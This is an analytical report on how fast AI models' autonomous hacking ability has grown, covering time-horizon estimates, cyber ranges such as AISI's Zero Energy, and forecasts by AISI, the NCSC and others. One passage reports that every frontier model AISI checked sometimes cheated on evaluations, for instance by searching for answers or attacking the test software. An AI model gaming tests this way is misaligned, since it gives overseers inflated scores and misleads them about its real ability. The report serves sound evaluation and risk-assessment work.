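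Longer attempts seem to help more with hacking than with some other tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps where a model can use it to search, check its results and revise its approach, all of which hacking exercises allow. In AISI's tests, the model also received a signal from the scaffold when it had succeeded, and a real intruder can often see this too.

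McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models hacked more successfully with the same inference compute, whatever the laboratories had changed in training. They counted a task as unlocked if a model solved it in at least two of its five attempts. Newer models unlocked more CTF tasks, especially hard ones, and solved unlocked tasks more reliably and with fewer output tokens. Improvements in models and increases in token budgets therefore reinforce each other.

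### Cheap changes to a finished model

An attacker can adapt a model after its developer releases it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how much someone could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on one H100, a common AI processor, for less than $36. The chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight hours provides less than 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pre-training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 200,000 times as much compute.

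The agent used a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. In a single attempt, it solved 58% of a test set of 36 school-level CTF tasks. The researchers tried five kinds of change, all without help from experts or stronger models:

- repeating the attempt from the beginning
- allowing more turns within an attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own successful attempts
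- having the model redesign the steps of its scaffold

Rewriting the instructions was the most effective of these methods within the eight-hour budget, raising the success rate by more than 40% of its starting value, to over 80%. Training on only 33 successful attempts also helped the model with tasks it had not practised on, but too much of this training made its attempts more alike, so repeated attempts helped less.

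Part of the improvement comes from how the researchers counted successes. The starting figure allows one attempt, while the best results count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. That is a fair measure for an attacker who can copy a program and work on it in private, but too generous for an attack on a login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues found smaller gains in settings where the agent could not start afresh. The tasks were also easy, and further repetition helped less and less, so the study gives no reason to expect a similar improvement from spending $36 on a frontier model facing a defended network.

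Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes the possible changes to a released model as a bubble around it, and argues that evaluators should test how far the bubble extends. Two people with the same model may therefore have hacking tools of quite different strength, even though the laboratory used the same training compute for both.

The scaffold can matter at the frontier as well. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 search 15 open-source software projects for flaws. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, while agents that coordinated and shared information found 266 using 27 million. If the number of flaws had risen only in proportion to the tokens, the coordinated search would have found about 87. Better organisation plausibly accounts for much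 of the rest. The token totals hardly support CyberScoop's view that such experiments are too expensive for most organisations, since AISI's most expensive runs, of up to 50 million tokens, cost less than $60. Tokens from Anthropic's strongest models would have to cost many times as much for the expense to rule out a serious attacker.

### Do smaller models do as well?

If cheap models could hack as well as the largest ones, the laboratories' growing training runs would matter less. In August 2026, XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), published findings that models below the frontier did well at many hacking tasks, CyberScoop reports. These models included the open-weight GLM-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.5. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says a cheaper model can overtake the frontier model because users can afford to run it for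 longer.

A cheaper model can cost less per success even if it succeeds less often. Suppose a frontier model succeeds in 20% of attempts at $10 each, and a cheaper model in 5% of attempts at $1 each. The frontier model costs $50 per success and the cheaper one costs $20. For the price of one frontier attempt, an attacker can make ten attempts with the cheaper model, which have a 40% chance of producing at least one success if they are independent. But more attempts won't help if the cheaper model can never complete the task.

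Ziegler says this was the case only half a year earlier, when an open model given a long task would "get lost". He says the cheaper models have recently become good enough for repetition to help. This fits AISI's finding that older models wasted large token budgets. Inference compute can make up for weaker training, but only if the model has already been trained to a certain level.

XBOW ran the tests itself and has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its product runs other companies' models inside its own scaffold, so it benefits if customers believe that a good system matters more than an expensive model. "Middle class" also describes a model's price and its rank among competitors, not the compute used to train it. The group includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which is small only by comparison with Mythos Preview. A developer may also have spent heavily on training a model that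 it sells cheaply.

XBOW also found large differences between versions of the same company's models. GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws in its tests, while GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without access to the source code than an earlier version did with it. The cause of this improvement is as hard to identify as the causes of the others.

AISLE, another security company, challenged the importance of scale more sharply, claiming that small open-weight models could also find flaws that Anthropic had credited Mythos Preview with discovering. Critics replied that AISLE had shown the models the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find that code itself.

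Finding a flaw in a whole program is much harder than recognizing one in a function shown in isolation. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), one of which is flawed, and a small model flags flawed functions 90% of the time but also flags 5% of sound ones. The model looks nearly as good as the best models when shown only the flawed function, but it raises about 500 false alarms when run on the whole program. A model that wrongly flags 0.1% of sound functions would raise about ten.

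The reply does not fully answer AISLE's point, though. A scaffold could feed the program to a small model one function at a time, and for some kinds of flaw a computer could test each alarm automatically. If running the model and the tests costs little enough, 500 false alarms are tolerable. This approach works less well when a flaw arises from how distant parts of a program interact, because no single function looks wrong. AISLE's result is good evidence that recognising a flaw no longer requires the largest models. To learn whether small models can also find flaws in whole programs at a reasonable cost, researchers would need to test them without pointing them to the right place.

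### Sufficient, necessary or one contributor

More compute does not seem to be enough by itself to make a model better at hacking. SWE-agent-LM had extra training but hacked badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a budget of 100 million tokens but made no further progress on AISI's simulated network. In both cases, the result depended on what the compute was used for and what the model could already do.

Somebody can improve an existing model's hacking with a few dollars of adaptation, so not every advance requires a larger training budget. But the cheap methods all depend on compute that someone else has already used. Wei and colleagues adapted a model that Alibaba had pre-trained at great expense. Zhuo and colleagues trained small models on practice sessions generated by DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, so part of the small models' skill came from another company's compute. Large training runs may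 therefore be necessary to reach a new level of ability first, while those who follow can reach the same level for much less.

The weaker form of the claim, in which compute is one contributor among several, fits all of this evidence. Larger models within a family usually hack better, longer attempts succeed more often, and better models achieve more with the same token budget. This is enough to support the argument about large-scale hacking, which requires only that hacking ability rise as laboratories spend more, even if compute is not the only cause. But the weaker form is a poor basis for prediction, because forecasting hacking ability from compute requires knowing how much ability a given increase in compute adds. For frontier models, only the laboratories have those figures, so outside evaluators have had to measure the trend directly by testing each new model as it appears.

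## How fast hacking ability has risen in tests

A success rate is a poor measure of long-run progress because it cannot rise above 100% and depends on how hard the evaluator made the tasks. A model that moves from 90% to 100% may have improved a little or a great deal. To compare models released years apart, evaluators need a scale without a ceiling, such as the time horizon, which AISI, METR and Lyptus Research all use.

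### From success rates to a doubling time

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a study of software work, and found that models' horizons doubled roughly every seven months. In July 2025 Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied it to hacking in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. The method has four steps:

1. Establish how long each task takes a skilled person, by timing experts or asking them for estimates.
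2. Have each model attempt every task.
3. For each model, fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of task length, and read off the length at which the curve passes 50% or 80%.
4. Plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve to them.

The third step uses a logistic curve:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(h − x)))

- P is the model's chance of completing the task.
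- x is the base-2 logarithm of the time a skilled person needs, so x rises by one whenever the task length doubles.
- h is the value of x at which the model succeeds half the time.
- a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Epoch AI fits the same kind of curve for its index of general ability, but it infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores. METR's main idea was to measure difficulty by how long a task takes humans.

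Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a is 0.7. Its chance of success is then 80% on 15-minute tasks, 20% on four-hour tasks and 6% on 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. If a stays the same from one model to the next, that ratio does too, and using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon gives a shorter horizon but the same doubling time.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. If an evaluator overestimates every time by a factor of two, every horizon comes out twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is still correct. An error that grows with task length also distorts the doubling time. If the evaluator underestimates the times for only the long tasks, the newest models' horizons come out too short, and progress looks slower than it was.

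A horizon also measures how long a task takes a human, not the model. AISI estimated that one reverse-engineering task (working out how a program functions without its source code) could take an expert about 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today.

### The published estimates

Peters combined five public sets of tasks, 552 in all, ranging from terminal commands that take a second or less to a competition problem that took the fastest team 25 hours. He estimated how long most of the tasks take people, with help from AI models. He had recorded times only for the 40 tasks from Cybench, based on how long the first team to solve each one had taken. Each model had one attempt per task. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months since 2019.

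Later that year Peters listed the main weaknesses of this work: it used single attempts, its time estimates were AI-assisted, and all the longer tasks came from CTF competitions. He and a colleague, Jack Payne, planned a larger study to correct them. Peters told his funders in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work had led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. The Lyptus study is therefore more a revision of the first study than an independent check on it.

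Ten security professionals helped establish the times for 291 tasks in the new study, published in 2026. The task sources included CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use flaws in real software, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, the best models in the study, had 50% horizons of just over three hours.

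The AI Security Institute (AISI) bases its estimates on its own CTF suite, which tests skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its May 2026 publication *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. Three months later, it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

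| Estimate | Tasks | Success level | Limit per attempt | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 552, from five public sets | 50% | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTF tasks | 2019 to mid-2025 | about 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | AISI's own CTF suite | 50% and 80% | not stated | up to November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | AISI's own CTF suite | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |
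| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 291, with times from ten professionals | 50% | 2 million tokens | 2019 to early 2026 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | the same | 50% | 2 million tokens | 2024 to early 2026 | 5.7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The success level explains little of the difference between the estimates, since AISI's November estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80% success. The period covered matters more. Lyptus got two quite different estimates from the same results by changing the starting year, which suggests that progress sped up around 2024. AISI's February estimate covers only the faster period.

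Peters' five months does not fit this pattern, because his trend also starts in 2019. The difference comes from the oldest models. A line that passes through six minutes in June 2025 and doubles every five months puts the November 2019 version of GPT-2 at about 0.03 seconds, but the shortest task in his study took half a second. Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds, a thousand times as long, and a trend that starts so much higher needs less growth to reach the same level. Peters' early figures were therefore extrapolations from tasks that the old models mostly failed, and his five months is close to Lyptus's 5.7 largely by coincidence.

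The horizons are even less comparable. Peters' best models managed six minutes in June 2025, and Lyptus's best managed 3.1 hours the following February. As a single series, those figures would mean five doublings in eight months, far faster than either study found. Much of the gap must come from differences between the tests. Peters stopped the models after 15 or 25 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command), while Lyptus allowed two million tokens. Peters also took his longest human times from elite teams, who work faster than the professionals METR had timed, which makes a model's horizon look shorter.

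Token budgets affect horizons even within one study. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. But the larger budget may not explain the whole increase. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes the higher figure as the result of re-running the model's failures. If so, the model got a second attempt at every task it had failed and kept its earlier successes. If attempts were independent and the slope matched the invented example above, a second attempt with the old budget would by itself raise a 3.1-hour horizon to more than seven hours. The true effect of a second attempt is probably smaller, because a model often fails twice for the same reason. An evaluator could separate the two effects by also re-running the failures with two million tokens.

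AISI has stronger evidence that the token budget also changes the measured speed of progress. Its *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose roughly in step with the time a human needs. A task ten times as long took about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where the newest models would do better than their predecessors. No model AISI had tested finished the 20-hour range "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

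For models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A 60% faster rate would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three months, but this is a rough conversion because the 4.7-month figure comes from a different set of models. The trend at 2.5 million tokens describes what an attacker gets from a small, fixed amount of computing, while the trend at 50 million is closer to what a patient attacker can achieve with a good model.

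All these trends are based on only a few models. Peters used seven, with none released between March 2022 and June 2024, partly because companies had withdrawn older models such as GPT-4. When AISI recalculated its February estimate leaving out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also applied the same start date to METR's results for software tasks and got 4.2 months. Hacking and general software ability have thus grown at a similar pace, as one would expect if hacking ability is largely a by-product.

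Although performance improved on average, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### How two models outgrew AISI's suite

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did so well on AISI's tasks in spring 2026 that their time horizons became almost impossible to measure. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

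To find an 80% horizon, an evaluator needs tasks long enough for the model to fail at least a fifth of the time. Neither model failed often enough on the longest tasks, so a curve that fell to 80% at 15 hours would fit the results about as well as one that fell to 80% at 150 hours. AISI could tell that both models were well above its 4.7-month trend, but not how far above, or whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

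AISI's July analysis puts the best models' 80% horizon at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. But 14 hours is longer than any task in the suite as AISI had described it in May. The fit includes a penalty that keeps the curve to moderate values when there are few failures, so the 14-hour figure depends a good deal on the statistical method. The two-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more under the same token limit. The finding that larger token budgets lengthen the horizon is much more reliable than either figure.

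As of late October 2026, AISI had not published a newer doubling time for hacking ability on its blog. The latest measured trends therefore predate GPT-6 Astra, and nobody appears to have published a cyber time horizon for that model.

Lyptus estimated that GLM-5, an open-weight model, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. That is also Lyptus's estimate of the recent doubling time, so GLM-5's horizon should be about half that of the best closed models. In July, AISI estimated that two later open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

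### Results on simulated networks

Cyber ranges can still show differences between models that solve nearly every short task. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps in "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a company network, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April 2026 and completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

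Published figures for GPT-5.5 differ. Digital Today's report on AISI's first evaluation of the model gives two complete runs out of ten, while AISI's post of May gives three. AISI does not explain the change in that post, but it may have repeated the test or reclassified a run. The difference is too small to matter, since a model with a 25% chance of finishing each run is about as likely to succeed twice in ten attempts as three times.

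The May post also covers a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three. Chance alone could easily explain that rise. The newer version's results on "Cooling Tower", the simulated industrial site, are stronger evidence of progress because it succeeded in three of ten attempts and no model had finished that range before. AISI notes that a later version of the same model can bring a notable gain without any new release, so a trend that counts only named models and their release dates can miss some progress.

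AISI did not calculate time horizons from the ranges because it had only two of them. If a model finishes a 20-hour exercise in six of ten attempts, that does not establish a 50% horizon of about 20 hours, because one network may not be typical of all 20-hour tasks.

### Zero Energy

AISI later built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company. Unlike each of the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate route to full control. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

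The network has three separately administered parts, for the company's offices, its system managers and its researchers. According to Help Net Security, its defences include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that watches each machine for malicious activity). The models started with a computer connected to the network but no passwords. The only guidance AISI gave them was their objective, which was to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account.

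| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. According to Engadget, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI tested a version of that model from shortly before its release and calculated the costs from OpenAI's public prices.

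GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 50 million tokens per run, which AISI uses for its harder CTF tasks, would have turned at least half of these successes into failures. The model also needed far fewer tokens than Mythos Preview, which used up to about 330 million per full takeover of an easier network, counting failed attempts.

AISI observed the two Astra models forming hypotheses about how the network's services behaved, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A model that can work out new methods, rather than only follow known ones, depends less on whether its training data covered a particular weakness.

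GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which shows that it is reliable on this network, although a model that fails one time in five would match that record about 7% of the time. The bigger limitation is that every attempt was against the same network, so a single weakness that AISI overlooked could explain all twelve successes. Testing the model on twelve different networks would have shown much more about how often it succeeds against hardened companies in general.

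AISI overlooked a misconfigured router that let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting computer. AISI had meant them to break into outward-facing machines first, so they skipped a stage of the attack, though they still had no passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol probably faced the same network, in which case the error does not explain why it failed and the Astra models succeeded. However, the error makes the result weaker evidence that a model can get through a hardened network's outer defences. AISI plans to correct the error and test models from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

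Several other conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company:

- The endpoint protection was automatic, and no security team, human or AI, responded to signs of an attack.
- AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well with the software running the simulation.
- The machines had only the security updates available before September 2026.
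- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off.

The feature that protects login secrets could matter a lot in a test whose goal was to obtain one. The missing updates matter more if the models used flaws that later updates fixed than if they relied on methods they devised themselves.

The network also differed from a typical company's in ways that do not clearly favour attackers or defenders. It was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. It had no old, neglected systems, which often help attackers, and no real employees to deceive. The goal was also narrow, since the models did not have to steal research or disrupt the company's work afterwards.

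AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post, because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a skilled person guiding the model could all improve them. This claim is reasonable for the same network but less convincing for well-defended companies, where Credential Guard would be on and people would respond to alarms.

The result also covers only one company's models. Infosecurity Magazine describes the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but it compares results on Zero Energy with results on "The Last Ones", a different test. AISI has said it plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy.

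Cheating can also distort the results of tests like these. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the test software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Because successful cheating produces a score that overstates a model's ability, AISI reviews the records by hand before publishing results, though it may miss a well-hidden case. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the models could not look up answers online.

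### Uneven gains

Irregular, which assessed GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. The results show which abilities improved.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges on real software and devices | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| CyScenarioBench, 10 long attack scenarios | 27% average success | 59% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
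| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber is the most realistic of the three because it uses current products without planted flaws. Astra found zero-days in these products that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. It also broke into the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript. However, Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such an attack, so Astra would have needed a second flaw to take over an ordinary user's computer.

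Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and Sol did worse on easy challenges than on medium or hard ones. Human predictions are evidently a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. This is also a problem for time horizons, because they rely on a human measure of difficulty.

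The long scenarios are probably a better measure of autonomous attack ability than the short tasks. Sol already succeeded at 94% of the simulated network attacks when they were presented as short, well-defined tasks, so Astra had little room to improve. On CyScenarioBench, where a model has to plan an operation and recover from its own mistakes, the average success rate more than doubled, and Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Similarly, Sol failed and Astra succeeded on Zero Energy, which involves many dependent steps.

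Evasion improved by one percentage point. There were only 22 short tasks across all three skills, so Irregular could easily have missed a modest gain, but it would probably have detected a rise as large as those on the long scenarios. Zero Energy could not have revealed a gain in evasion, because nobody was watching the network. Hacking ability has risen fastest mostly on tests in which a model doesn't need to avoid detection.

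## Forecasts of large-scale hacking and how they turned out

A doubling time describes past test results, and extending the trend by another year makes it a forecast. Governments, laboratories and independent researchers have also forecast when models would reach a dangerous level of ability and how much harm attackers would do with them. Forecasts of test results are the easiest to check, because an evaluator eventually publishes a score. Forecasts of dangerous ability are harder to check, because the answer depends on the definition of "dangerous" and on who decides whether a model meets it. Forecasts of harm are the hardest to check, because many victims keep attacks quiet and investigators often can't tell how much of the work an AI did.

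### Forecasts of test results

In December 2025, the British government published a doubling time of about eight months for some cyber tasks in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had lowered its internal estimate to 4.7 months. It published that figure in May, by which time Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already performed well above that trend. For several months, anyone planning from the latest public figure was using a rate that AISI considered too slow.

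AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. If that model was on the trend, the best models should have reached about 29 minutes by the end of April 2026 with a doubling time of eight months, or about 45 minutes with a doubling time of 4.7 months. AISI's later figure for the best models, with the same token limit, was about two hours, nearly three times the 45 minutes expected from the faster trend.

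AISI had warned that its curve was "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The warning is fair, but ministers and security teams who must plan for next year have few other numbers to use.

AISI explicitly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardened simulated network. In early September OpenAI released a model that could, and in November it released another. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, according to Engadget. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as saying that the range "was solved the first time we used it".

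AISI had some reason for its prediction, because before April 2026 no publicly released model had completed even "The Last Ones", a much weaker network. The prediction implied a gap of at least eight months between the first success on the weaker network and the release of a model that could solve the harder one. The Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that the actual gap was five months.

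The same article reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and that progress still exceeded them. Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction are probably reacting too little to each surprise, because a good forecast should need lowering about as often as raising. A few upward revisions in one year could also be due to chance.

Hard tests take a long time to build, which is part of the difficulty. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. If the best models' time horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would more than double in that time. A network that is far too hard for any model when the designers start may therefore be only slightly too hard when they finish.

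The router error in Zero Energy let the models skip the first stage of the attack, so AISI's forecast, though wrong for the network as built, might have been right for the network AISI intended to build. Because both Astra models came out in 2026, AISI could settle this by running them on the corrected network.

### Forecasts of a dangerous level of ability

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High cyber capability, but it gave no probability or date. Two months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. The warning was therefore accurate, but OpenAI made both the warning and the classification used to judge it.

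The warning also covered only High, the lower of OpenAI's two levels. OpenAI assigned Astra the higher level, Critical, less than nine months later, so a customer who had prepared for High in December would have had little notice of a model rated Critical.

According to cursdeguvernare.ro, the Astra models' original research in Zero Energy has since given the Critical rating some outside support. It bears on the condition of planning and completing a whole attack, for which OpenAI had published less evidence. However, the models started inside the network, so they did not show that they could carry out an attack from the beginning.

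In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a broader warning. Its three-page statement said that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Raphael Satter of Reuters wrote that the statement was light on details and mostly repeated standard security advice.

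Events since June fit the warning about attack. OpenAI rated a model Critical within three months, and AISI published the Zero Energy results within six months. But "months" could mean three or twenty, and it is unclear from the officials' phrase what would count as a transformation. Critics could hardly call the forecast wrong before mid-2028, and even then its defenders could point to some large change. The forecast was also less bold than it would have been a year earlier, because Mythos Preview had already completed "The Last Ones" in April.

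The American cyber defence agency CISA, which signed the statement, cited AI threats when it cut the deadline for government officials to deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days. This shows that the agency took the danger seriously enough to impose extra work on its own government, but it doesn't show that the statement's timeline was right.

### Forecasts of harm

The NCSC has made the most detailed forecasts of what attackers would do with AI. It uses a scale, shared by British intelligence analysts, that gives words approximate probabilities:

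| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Remote chance | 5% or less |

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by making existing methods work better. It also estimated how much AI would help different attackers at each stage of an attack, using the grades minimal, moderate, "uplift" and significant.

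| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states and organised criminals | Less-skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | moderate | moderate | uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | uplift | uplift | significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | realistic possibility of uplift | minimal | moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | minimal | minimal | none |
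| Stealing data | uplift | uplift | uplift |

The general forecast seems to have been right. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) describes criminals using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. But the NCSC was judging its own forecast, which gave no figure for the increase, so almost any rise would have confirmed it. Attacks might also have increased without AI.

The estimate for movement through a network has proved the least accurate. The NCSC expected this stage to depend on human expertise in the near term. In September 2025, within the estimate's two-year period, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had Claude do most of the work in a spying campaign, including moving through victims' networks, while people made the main decisions. At least one group therefore got more than minimal uplift. In April 2026, three months after the period ended, Mythos Preview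 completed an attack on a simulated company network on its own. The estimate may still have been right for most attackers during those two years, since one campaign is little evidence about the rest.

The reasoning behind the estimate is also outdated. The NCSC thought that advanced uses would be limited to attackers with expertise, money and good training data, and that data was the main obstacle to automating several parts of an attack. This would have been true if attackers had needed to build their own hacking models, but laboratories trained general-purpose models that could hack, so outsiders did not need to supply any data. For someone who wants to misuse a closed model, the main obstacle is now often its safeguards.

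The NCSC explicitly assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning systems that transform society. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, probably don't meet that definition, but AISI's estimates suggest that hacking ability grew faster after they arrived. A forecast based on the NCSC's assumption could therefore underestimate how fast hacking ability would grow, even if the assumption was correct.

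The NCSC issued a new assessment in May 2025, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Its most specific forecast is that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027". On the NCSC's scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 25% to 35%, so one such attack would be only weak evidence that the NCSC had judged the odds badly.

The next sentence is more definite and gives no probability: "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." The break-in at Hugging Face and the Astra models' success on Zero Energy are evidence against this. But the Hugging Face attack came from a laboratory's test, not from criminals or a hostile state, so whether it counts depends on how one reads the forecast. Zero Energy was a simulation, and according to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions that it provides no evidence that a model could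 "evade a capable security operations team".

"To 2027" is ambiguous too. If the period ends when 2027 begins, it is almost over, and the forecast's outcome depends on whether Hugging Face counts. If it includes all of 2027, attacks during that year could still prove the NCSC wrong.

According to the 2025 assessment, skilled attackers were also highly likely to use AI automation by 2027 to help them evade detection and operate at larger scale. The evidence is stronger for scale than for evasion, where Irregular's tests found almost no recent gain. Those tests do not refute the forecast, because they measured models working alone, and an expert might still use a model to hide an attack, for instance by having it rewrite malware quickly.

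Another forecast was that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks that use it, which had already fallen to days. CISA's three-day limit suggests that officials believe this is happening. By December 2026, the NCSC was telling organisations to fix flaws within hours, according to Help Net Security. Neither deadline measures how quickly attackers act, since officials may set tighter deadlines because they expect faster attacks or because they have seen them.

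The NCSC's assessment describes "a risk" that AI developers will put fast releases ahead of security, but the press release summarising it, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, says they "will almost certainly" do so. Developers' behaviour in 2026 was mixed. OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic held back Mythos for four months. These actions are compatible with a risk but are evidence against near certainty, at least for the leading laboratories. The press release is the clearest example in this section of an official warning that was too pessimistic.

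The NCSC's most confident forecasts were generally the hardest to get wrong. It was almost certain that AI would "continue to make elements of cyber intrusion operations more effective and efficient", which would be true even if models only wrote better phishing emails. Its forecast about full automation was much more useful to someone planning a defence, but the NCSC could give that outcome only a middling probability. Its 2025 assessment also says that "technical surprise is likely", and Haigh now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

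### Forecasts that cannot yet be judged

In December 2026, Haigh forecast that open-weight models would probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. He based this on AISI's measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. He gave the lag as four to six months, but AISI's published range was four to seven months.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, so an equivalent open-weight model would arrive between January and April 2027 if the lag were four to seven months. With the ten-month lag that AISI sometimes measured in 2025, it would arrive in July 2027. Haigh's forecast would still come true if the lag grew to almost 16 months.

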